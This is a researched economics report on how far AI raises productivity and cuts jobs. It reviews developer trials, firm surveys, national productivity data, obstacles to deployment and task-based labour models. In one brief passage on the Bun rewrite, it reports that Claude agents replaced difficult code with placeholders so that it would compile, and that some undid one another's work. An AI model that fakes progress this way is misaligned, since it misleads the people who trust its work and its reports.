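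*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts most productivity estimates for early AI tools at 15–50%. These are mostly measured gains, and today's much stronger models would probably produce larger ones on the same assignments. But the laboratory tasks were short and came with everything the person needed, which favours AI. The studies also mix time savings with gains in output per hour, and a 20% cut in time is the same as a 25% rise in output per hour.

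Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled trials in conditions closer to ordinary work, covering 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers randomly chosen to receive an assistant that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks than the others. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 6% to 46%.

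### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in its first trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who did 246 tasks on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025.

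The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, since the trial was small and the tools are well over a year old. The developers' mistake matters more for the question of job loss. They misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 39 percentage points, and got the direction wrong, on work they had just done. Many of the figures that firms quote about AI come from asking people how much time it saves them, and this trial is a good reason to discount such figures.

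METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. The table gives METR's (2026) results, where a minus sign means that AI saved time.

| Developers | Period | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
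| 10 of them, second trial | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so it does not establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks the developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that the trial understated the gain because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

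These omissions bias the result toward smaller time savings, because they remove the tasks on which AI saves the most time. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task took.

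*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and people. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, using values deliberately chosen to lean high. In a late-2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a much larger productivity boost of 50%, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. Part of the difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff use its tools more than most people do, but the 50% figure is self-reported by employees of the company that sells the tool.

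The newest tools will be harder to test in randomised trials, which need people who are willing to work without AI. Most of the evidence on agents therefore comes from records of ordinary work, in which developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

### From code to finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from January 2024 to April 2026 for 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it joins the main program.

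The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase came from AI by comparing the change in developers' output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. The rest of the increase reached all developers at about the same time, in early 2026. It may have come from better models, AI code reviewers or something unrelated to AI, so the effect of AI lies between 46% and 109%.

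The gain depended heavily on how much people used the tools. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while average users gained 5–26% and light users gained nothing. High output may partly cause heavy use, because developers with a lot to build have more reason to use an agent. The gain was also larger in newer code projects, at about 44% in those started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's first result, which came from developers working on mature projects.

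The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target based on a count gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise. That is encouraging but only a rough check on quality, because it misses faults that nobody has noticed and faults that someone fixed in a later change. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%, while AI reviewers came to cover 84%.

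The company is an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than an industry average. The study also stops at the pull request, which is still some way from a product customers can use.

Demirer and colleagues followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until the task is done.

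| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of the level without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

A developer who produces 17 times as much code publishes only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to steps that people still do, such as reviewing. If the company that doubled its pull requests followed a similar pattern, its customers got far less than twice as much new software.

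The 30% may somewhat understate output, because one release can contain more features than it used to. Public GitHub data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. But app stores show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, while total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Either the additional apps are poor or people have been slow to find them.

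The gains have grown with each generation of tools, however. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. With both kinds of agent added, the increases were 180% and 30%. It is reasonable to expect larger increases in releases if agents keep improving, but that is a projection. Generative AI has also advanced furthest in programming, so the gains in other office jobs are probably smaller than 30%.

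### Why saving 5% of hours need not remove 5% of jobs

The time AI can save on a task is limited by the share of the week the task takes up. Suppose a firm has 100 office workers on 40-hour weeks, and each spends four hours a week, or 10% of the time, writing routine emails. If AI halves that time, each worker saves two hours, or 5% of the week, and the firm saves 200 hours a week, the equivalent of five full-time jobs. Even if AI wrote every email without help, workers would save at most 10% of their time.

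The saved time is spread across 100 workers, though, at two hours each. To manage with 95, the firm would have to give five people's entire jobs to the others, including all the work that AI did not speed up. The five would leave 190 hours of work behind, and the remaining 95 would have exactly 190 spare hours, so every spare hour would have to go to the departed workers' tasks, and every remaining worker would have to be able to do them. If the firm consists of separate teams of ten, each team has saved only half of one worker's time.

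If each worker also spends half an hour a week checking the AI's emails, the firm saves 150 hours instead of 200, the equivalent of fewer than four jobs. The firm may keep everyone and produce about 5% more, if it can sell the extra output. Or it could leave five posts unfilled as people quit, which would be displacement. So a 5% saving would let the firm cut roughly five jobs at most without producing less, and it might cut none.

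### What Danish workers did with the time

The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from Denmark, where researchers could link workers' answers about AI to official records of their pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses survey responses from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, collected in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks, customer support specialists and software developers.

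Workers report saving little time with AI. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3% for users. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* reported 2.8%, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week. A worker would save the same amount by halving the time spent on tasks that fill 5.6% of the week. Savings varied widely, and at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied a company chatbot and trained staff, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

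Most users (85%) said they moved some of the time they saved to other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Of the new AI-related work that people reported, 35% was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers reported checking whether a chatbot had written students' homework, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots.

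Humlum and Vestergaard measured the effects on pay and hours by comparing chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, using records up to December 2024. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their margins of error rule out an average change of more than 2% in either. This held for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their headcount differently from others, either overall or for early-career workers.

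The result for hours is more informative than the result for earnings. If users had used all of their 2.8% time saving to work fewer hours, the researchers would probably have seen it. A saving this small would barely show in pay, because the earlier version estimated that only 3–7% of the gain reached workers' pay, which would mean a rise of 0.1–0.2%. The lack of a pay rise is therefore not evidence that AI failed to save time.

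The study has two limits that matter for forecasts. It ends in December 2024, when most workers had chatbots and few had agents. It also compares users with non-users, so it would miss any change that affected both equally, such as employers everywhere deciding to hire less.

### What executives report

Executives see the whole firm, though their answers are also self-reports. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped run most of the surveys and recruit the executives, so the sample is much better than a typical business poll's. The survey found that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same of the number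 of people they employed.

The same executives expected more over the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI on their own firm over three years | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment | −0.7% |

By these answers, about half of the productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. American executives expected a larger productivity gain, of 2.25%. A 0.7% cut in employment amounts to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. That is far below Amodei's forecast, which implies at least 10 million more unemployed people in the United States alone. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, only around 5% of firms expected AI to reduce their employment by more than 5%.

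Executives may be poor at forecasting AI's effects. Those in this survey used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week and answered before the stronger models of 2026 came out. Their answers also leave out firms that do not exist yet, which may hire people or take business from older firms with larger staffs. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, so managers and staff disagree on the direction of the change.

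A second survey had somewhat more positive results on productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that American executives reported gains, which varied by industry, and expected them to strengthen in 2026. The respondents were 734 senior financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, the researchers wrote in a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. Both surveys can be right, since the average gain can be positive even when most firms have gained nothing. But neither measured output directly, and chief financial officers who have just approved an AI budget may be inclined to see a return on it.

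### National productivity in 2026

If AI were saving a lot of labour across the economy, output per hour should be rising quickly, and the latest American figure looks like a sign of this. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2% over the three months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the fastest growth since 2020. Output grew while total hours stayed the same. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) suggested that this could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in a growing economy.

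Quarterly figures vary a lot, however. Productivity rose by 2.4% over the full year. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% rate in the previous business cycle but about the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

Some of the recent productivity growth probably has nothing to do with people working faster. Tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, so their departure raises the average. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, makes this point and adds that a fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far and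 think the pickup reflects factors that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

Spending on AI equipment can also raise output per hour without making firms better at using what they have. Economists therefore also look at total factor productivity, which adjusts for the equipment and other resources that workers have and has grown only modestly. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a period of fast productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the probability was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity. The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, before the computer boom became obvious in the data, so the low figure does not rule out a boom that is just beginning.

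Industry data offer slightly better evidence. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity had grown faster in industries that had adopted more AI. But a few industries accounted for most of the national rise in productivity growth, and AI adoption explained little of it. The clearest candidate for a gain from AI is the information sector, which includes software publishing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. That agrees with the studies of developers, although an industry total can't separate AI from other causes.

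A gain as small as the Danish one would be nearly impossible to detect in the national productivity figures. If 40% of workers saved 3% of their hours, and firms turned all of that time into output, productivity would be about 1.2% higher, or 0.4 percentage points a year over three years. The latest revision raised the annual growth rate by almost as much, from the 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

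The figures can rule out much larger gains. If half of all workers had cut the time their work takes by a fifth, which is within the range found in early experiments, national productivity would be about 11% higher. Over three years, that would add roughly 3.6 percentage points a year, more than last year's total productivity growth. Some workers may well have gained that much, but half the workforce has not yet turned gains of that size into output.

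## Why do firms get less from AI than test scores suggest?

By February 2026, experts in blind comparisons preferred AI's work to a professional's more often than not. But around the same time, most executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee. Part of this gap comes from the tests, which supply a complete assignment and end when the AI hands in its work, and the rest arises inside firms.

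### Context that nobody has written down

An accounts payable clerk may have learned on the job that one supplier always sends its invoices twice, or that a certain manager approves bills only on Fridays. These facts may not be in any file, and an AI agent that has only the files will sometimes pay that supplier twice.

Epoch AI ran into the problem of missing context when it tried AI models on its own work. Hong and colleagues report that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. New office staff learn much of their job from examples of how colleagues did it before. Missing context may also explain why He and colleagues found smaller gains from AI in older code projects, where developers hold more of the knowledge in their memories.

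### Checking and correcting the output

Hong and colleagues point out that when AI's work falls short, someone has to find and fix each mistake. Finding the mistakes can take longer than fixing them, because they could be anywhere.

Suppose a report takes six hours to draft and two to review. AI cuts the drafting to one hour, but the review doubles to four hours because the reviewer now has to check every figure and source. The total falls from eight hours to five, a saving of 37.5%, although drafting is six times faster. Even if AI produced the draft instantly, the review would still take four hours.

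The firm might not save any money. Reviewers are usually more senior than drafters. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs three times as much as an hour of a drafter's, the cost of each report rises from the equivalent of 12 drafting hours to 13.

Review can also limit how much the firm produces. A reviewer working 40 hours a week used to review 20 reports and can now review only 10. To keep producing 20 reports a week, the firm would need two reviewers instead of one, but only half a drafter instead of three. Its staff would fall from 4 to 2.5, and all of the lost jobs would be junior. A large deployment gap therefore doesn't necessarily protect entry-level workers.

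### Responsibility for errors and professional sign-off

A firm is responsible for its AI's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but the same principle would apply to a wrong tax filing or a faulty contract. A firm therefore has good reason to have a person check such work, even if AI rarely gets it wrong.

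Few firms let AI make decisions alone. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports on a European Commission survey of small and medium-sized companies. The survey covered AI and "algorithmic management", software that helps managers assign work or judge performance. Of these companies, 42% used such tools, but only 2% fully automated decisions.

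The law requires a person to do some professional tasks. A doctor or another licensed prescriber generally has to authorise a drug refill, which may be why that task never showed up in Claude's traffic. Anthropic's researchers also cite representing clients in court as legal work that AI still cannot do. Even if a model scored 100% on a test of either task, the law would have to change before a firm could use it without a person.

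### Privacy rules, old software and poor data

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks firms why they decided against using AI. The table gives their 2025 answers, as reported in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026).

| Reason | Firms with 50–249 employees | Firms with 250 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Worries about breaking privacy rules | 8.0% | 9.3% |
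| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Missing or poor data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 2.1% | 1.6% |

These percentages look small because they are shares of all EU firms with at least ten employees, while only those that had considered AI and rejected it gave reasons. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), puts that group at 11.1% of all firms of that size. Lack of expertise was a reason for 7.76% of all firms, or about 70% of those that had rejected AI.

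Firms that never considered AI didn't answer the question in the last row, so the figure is weak evidence for Markeviciute's conclusion that most firms understand AI might be useful to them.

Privacy rules and old software can stop a firm from using a model that would do the task well. An insurer may not be allowed to send medical records to an outside AI company, and an AI agent can't correct an invoice in an accounting program it can't operate. Finnish firms complained about incompatible systems and missing data more than firms in almost any other EU country. They are also among the heaviest users of AI, so many firms probably discover these obstacles only when they try to use AI.

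### The cost of reorganising work

To turn scattered time savings into whole jobs, a firm has to redesign the work, connect AI to its systems, decide who checks what and retrain people.

The best evidence on this comes from a supplement to the US Census Bureau's business survey, which about 117,000 firms answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that firms that used AI in more business functions, such as marketing or IT, and invested more in it were more likely to have cut employment. After accounting for those two factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and the number of tasks workers used AI for. This fits the Danish finding that chatbot users' hours did not change. The survey results are only correlations, though, and firms already planning to cut staff may have been keener to invest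 in AI.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the association of European chambers of commerce, similarly found that output per worker was higher where more firms had adopted AI. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which firms typically build into a workflow. But the link may exist because more productive firms adopt AI sooner. Yotzov and colleagues also found higher use among productive firms, and among younger ones, which have fewer old habits and systems to replace.

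### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American firms with employees used AI in some part of the business, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates these Census Bureau figures.

The Census Bureau has changed its question twice. In November 2025 it stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", so earlier figures are much lower and not comparable. In October 2026, because of an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms reporting AI use was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and 24.2% in the first with the new one, so the renaming probably had little effect.

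These figures count a five-person plumbing firm the same as a large bank. AI use is much higher among large firms, so the firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26 were only 18% of the total but employed 32% of workers. Counting all firms equally probably explains much of the difference from Yotzov and colleagues' finding that 69% of firms use AI. Workers also use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. About 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

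Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, the latest year with data for the whole EU. That was up from 7.7% in 2021, and national figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. In Finland, which has newer data, the share rose 17 percentage points in a single year to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

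All these figures count any use of AI, so a firm qualifies if someone there used it to write one advertisement. The last two rows of the table show that deep use is much rarer.

| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI for anything | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees using AI for anything | Average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% |
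| EU firms with ten or more employees using AI for anything | 2025 | 20% |
| Finnish firms using AI for anything | Spring 2026 | 55% |
| US firms using AI in at least four business functions | Winter 2025–26 | About 8% |
| US firms that had replaced more than a small number of tasks with AI | Winter 2025–26 | Under 2% |

The 8% follows from Bonney and colleagues' finding that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions. The last row is an upper limit. Since 66% of users said AI only augmented their tasks, at most 34% had replaced any. Bonney and colleagues also found that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number, so at most 10% of users, or under 2% of all firms, had replaced more than that. These figures are approximate because only about a tenth of the businesses surveyed responded. Deep use has probably grown since.

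Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well, though they have slightly underestimated it lately. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by November, 25% were using it. If that share keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year, half of American firms will be using AI for something by late 2029. Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs would require much deeper use by May 2030, at least among the large employers that have most of the jobs.

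### Firms that reorganised around agents

A few firms have got far more out of AI by building the work around agents. The best-documented case is Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript software, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that kept causing bugs in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

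Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote up a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth corrected them. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The agents then fixed about 16,000 errors the Rust compiler had found, and kept working until the new program passed all of Bun's existing tests.

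The agents also made mistakes that a new employee probably wouldn't. Some undid one another's work, and some got code to compile by replacing the difficult parts with placeholders. Sumner mostly handled these problems by changing the agents' instructions, not by repairing the code by hand.

The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same job by hand. He also says Bun would never have spent that year on it, so the rewrite did not replace three engineers.

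GitHub similarly used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, while GitHub kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The 128 pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each. People reviewed them, but at that size the automated tests must have done much of the checking.

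*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), a critical look at the project, notes that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The headlines left out the team that backed the engineer. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*).

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024 (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*).

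Engineers increasingly direct Claude and review what it writes, so the 90% figure does not measure Claude's share of their work. In the report example, the firm would save only 37.5% of the hours even if AI wrote the whole draft. The 45-fold increase is also a weak measure of output, because Demirer and colleagues found that software releases grow far less than lines of code.

All three companies sell AI for programming or belong to a company that does. Sumner works for Anthropic and used a version of Claude that the public could not yet buy, while Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Anthropic made its filing while preparing to sell shares to the public. False statements in such a filing can bring lawsuits, so the figures are probably accurate, but the company chose which ones to publish. These firms also have unusually good access to AI and staff who know how to use it. The examples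 are good evidence of what agents can do under favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary firm would get from them.

### Why software may be a special case

Software work, especially translating an existing program, lacks most of the obstacles found in other office work. The table compares the Bun rewrite with the work of an accounts payable department.

| Obstacle | Bun rewrite | Accounts payable |
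|---|---|---|
| Context | The old code specified what the new code had to do | Partly in the clerks' heads |
| Checking | More than a million automatic checks in each full test run | Someone compares documents and asks colleagues |
| Cost of an error | Sumner could delay the release until the tests passed | The firm may not recover a wrong payment |
| Access | Agents could read and edit all the code | Accounting software, email and phone calls |
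| Reorganising | One engineer could change the process | Several departments have to agree |

The tests matter most. Bun's tests were in a different language from the program, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. This is like cutting the review in the report example from four hours to a few minutes. Most offices have no comparable tests. Software can check that an invoice adds up, but no test can show that a legal memo gives good advice or that a marketing plan will work.

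Even in software, most projects are harder than translating existing code. A new feature has no old version to compare it with, and somebody has to decide what it should do. This is probably part of why studies of ordinary development find smaller gains than the Bun case suggests.

### A delay or a lasting gap

The deployment gap may be mostly a delay. In his January essay, Amodei argued that he expects such gaps to close within months. Hong and colleagues expect a firm to save little while a person must still check everything, then to hand the task over once AI is reliable enough. Epoch has begun to hand over simple charts. In an earlier trial there, AI failed at the researcher Anson Ho's own tasks, but he forecast that it would succeed at them by the end of the decade.

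Evidence from Finland partly supports this view. In 2025, Finnish firms were among the most likely in the EU to report incompatible systems and poor data, yet a year later more than half of them used AI. Those obstacles evidently didn't stop firms from adopting AI, though the figure doesn't show how deeply they use it.

If the gap is a delay, the time people spend reviewing each piece of AI work should fall as models improve. Gains like Bun's should spread to work without automated tests, and many more firms should hand whole tasks to AI. In the report example, review might drop from four hours to one, which would cut the total to two hours and raise the saving to 75%.

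The other reading is that part of the gap will last. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice, and the firm is still responsible for them. Some professions will still require a human signature, and some customers will insist on a person. If so, drafting will keep getting faster while review time stops falling, and most firms will use AI without employing many fewer people. If the reviewer still needed four hours for each report, the saving could never exceed 50%.

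Some of these obstacles will probably last longer than others. Missing expertise and old software look temporary, because firms can hire people and replace systems. Legal sign-off requirements could last for decades, but they cover only some office work, and lawmakers can change them.

Checking is the hardest to predict, and it affects nearly every office job. He and colleagues found that human review fell without a rise in reversed code, which favours the view that the gap is a delay. But AI reviewers and automated tests were available to do some of that checking. Stronger evidence would come from work such as legal research or financial analysis, where a person usually has to judge the result. If firms that have used agents for such work for several years still spend as long checking each piece as they did at first, part of the gap is probably lasting.

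## When does automating tasks reduce the number of jobs?

If the deployment gap closed and AI did at work everything it can do in tests, firms might still employ as many people as before, or far fewer. The number of jobs also depends on how much more customers buy when a service gets cheaper and on what staff do with the time they save, and no benchmark measures either. Premise 4, that firms use AI to replace labour rather than to raise output, therefore needs economic evidence.

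### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists often start from the task model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats production as a range of tasks, each done either by people or by capital (machines and software). The wage bill, the total employers pay their workers, equals the value of output times labour's share of it.

When software takes over a task, labour's share falls (the displacement effect). But the work gets cheaper, so output grows and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines can also appear, and these raise labour's share again (the reinstatement effect).

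In the simplest version, the tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N, machines do those up to a point I, and labour's share of the value produced is N − I. With N at 1 and I at 0.4, workers receive 60%. If automation moves I to 0.5, they receive 50%, and output must rise by 20% to keep the wage bill where it was. Alternatively, new tasks could move N to 1.1, which would bring labour's share back to 60%.

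Mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. If an hour of work costs $30, software that does it for $27 displaces as much labor as software that does it for $3, but it saves so little that output hardly grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" and give automated customer service as one example.

They also estimated the net result of these effects in the United States. The table shows how much each effect added to or subtracted from the wage bill per head of population each year.

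| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total growth in the wage bill per head, including smaller effects | +2.5% | +1.33% |

After the war, new tasks made up for nearly all the displacement. From 1987 they made up for only half, and the shortfall reduced labour demand by about 10% over 30 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement and the effect of new tasks from changes in each industry's labour share, without observing tasks directly. If that share fell for another reason, such as firms gaining the power to charge more, their estimate would wrongly count the fall as automation.

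### A service with 100 staff

How much the productivity effect helps a particular occupation depends mostly on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Take a service with 100 staff that automates 40% of its work. Labour is its only cost, the AI is free, and the price falls in proportion to cost, to 60% of the old level. If the elasticity is ε, sales rise to 0.6^(−ε) times their old level, and each unit needs 60% of the labour it did before:

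jobs = 100 × 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 100 × 0.6^(1−ε)

With an elasticity of 0.5, the quantity sold rises by 29% and about 77 jobs remain. With an elasticity of 1, it rises by 67% and all 100 jobs remain. With an elasticity of 1.5, it more than doubles and the number of jobs rises to about 129. The dividing line is 1 because all revenue goes to wages in this example, so the number of jobs follows total customer spending, which rises after a price cut when elasticity is above 1.

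The assumptions are favourable to employment. The table shows what happens to the number of jobs when one of them fails.

| Assumption | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 77 | 100 | 129 |
| AI costs a tenth of the old price per unit | 72 | 86 | 102 |
| Wages are only half of costs | 67 | 75 | 84 |
| The firm keeps the savings and does not cut its price | 60 | 60 | 60 |

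When wages are half of costs, the price falls by only 20%, and the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.3 to keep all 100 jobs. But customers who pay less for this service can spend the difference on others, which creates jobs elsewhere, and people may be needed to check the AI's work.

The elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant when prices fall a lot. If the service automated 90% of its work, an elasticity of 1.5 would imply 316 jobs, but only if customers bought 32 times as much. An elasticity of 0.5 would leave 32 jobs. Amodei's remark about the remaining 10% of the job therefore depends on the elasticity averaging at least 1 over the whole fall in price.

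### Tasks that depend on one another

In the example, the firm can remove the 40% without affecting the rest. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume instead that each task affects the value of the others. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. In their model, the value of a job's output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks.

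Suppose a job has five tasks, each done for eight hours a week at quality 1, so output is also 1. If AI takes over two of the tasks at the same quality, the worker has 13.3 hours for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.67, and output rises to 1.67³, or about 4.6. Output would still rise a little if the AI did its two tasks half as well as the person had (0.5² × 4.6 is about 1.2), but it would fall if the AI did them only 40% as well.

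These gains are too large to take literally. The model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time spent, but few reports get 67% better with 67% more hours. Still, the model explains why partial automation can raise a worker's pay, and why exposure scores, which add tasks up, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

The evidence for this "focus" effect is modest. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports an experiment that rotated supermarket cashiers between the usual job, scanning goods and taking payment, and a partly automated version. Cashiers put more effort into the task they still had and became more productive. This doesn't show how automation affects the number of jobs, since a shop with faster cashiers may need fewer of them.

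The model also suggests that job losses could come suddenly. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm gets a more productive employee. If that task is the last one, the firm saves the whole salary. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result for a different reason. When doing one task makes people better at related ones, automating the first few tasks changes output little, and automating the rest changes it more.

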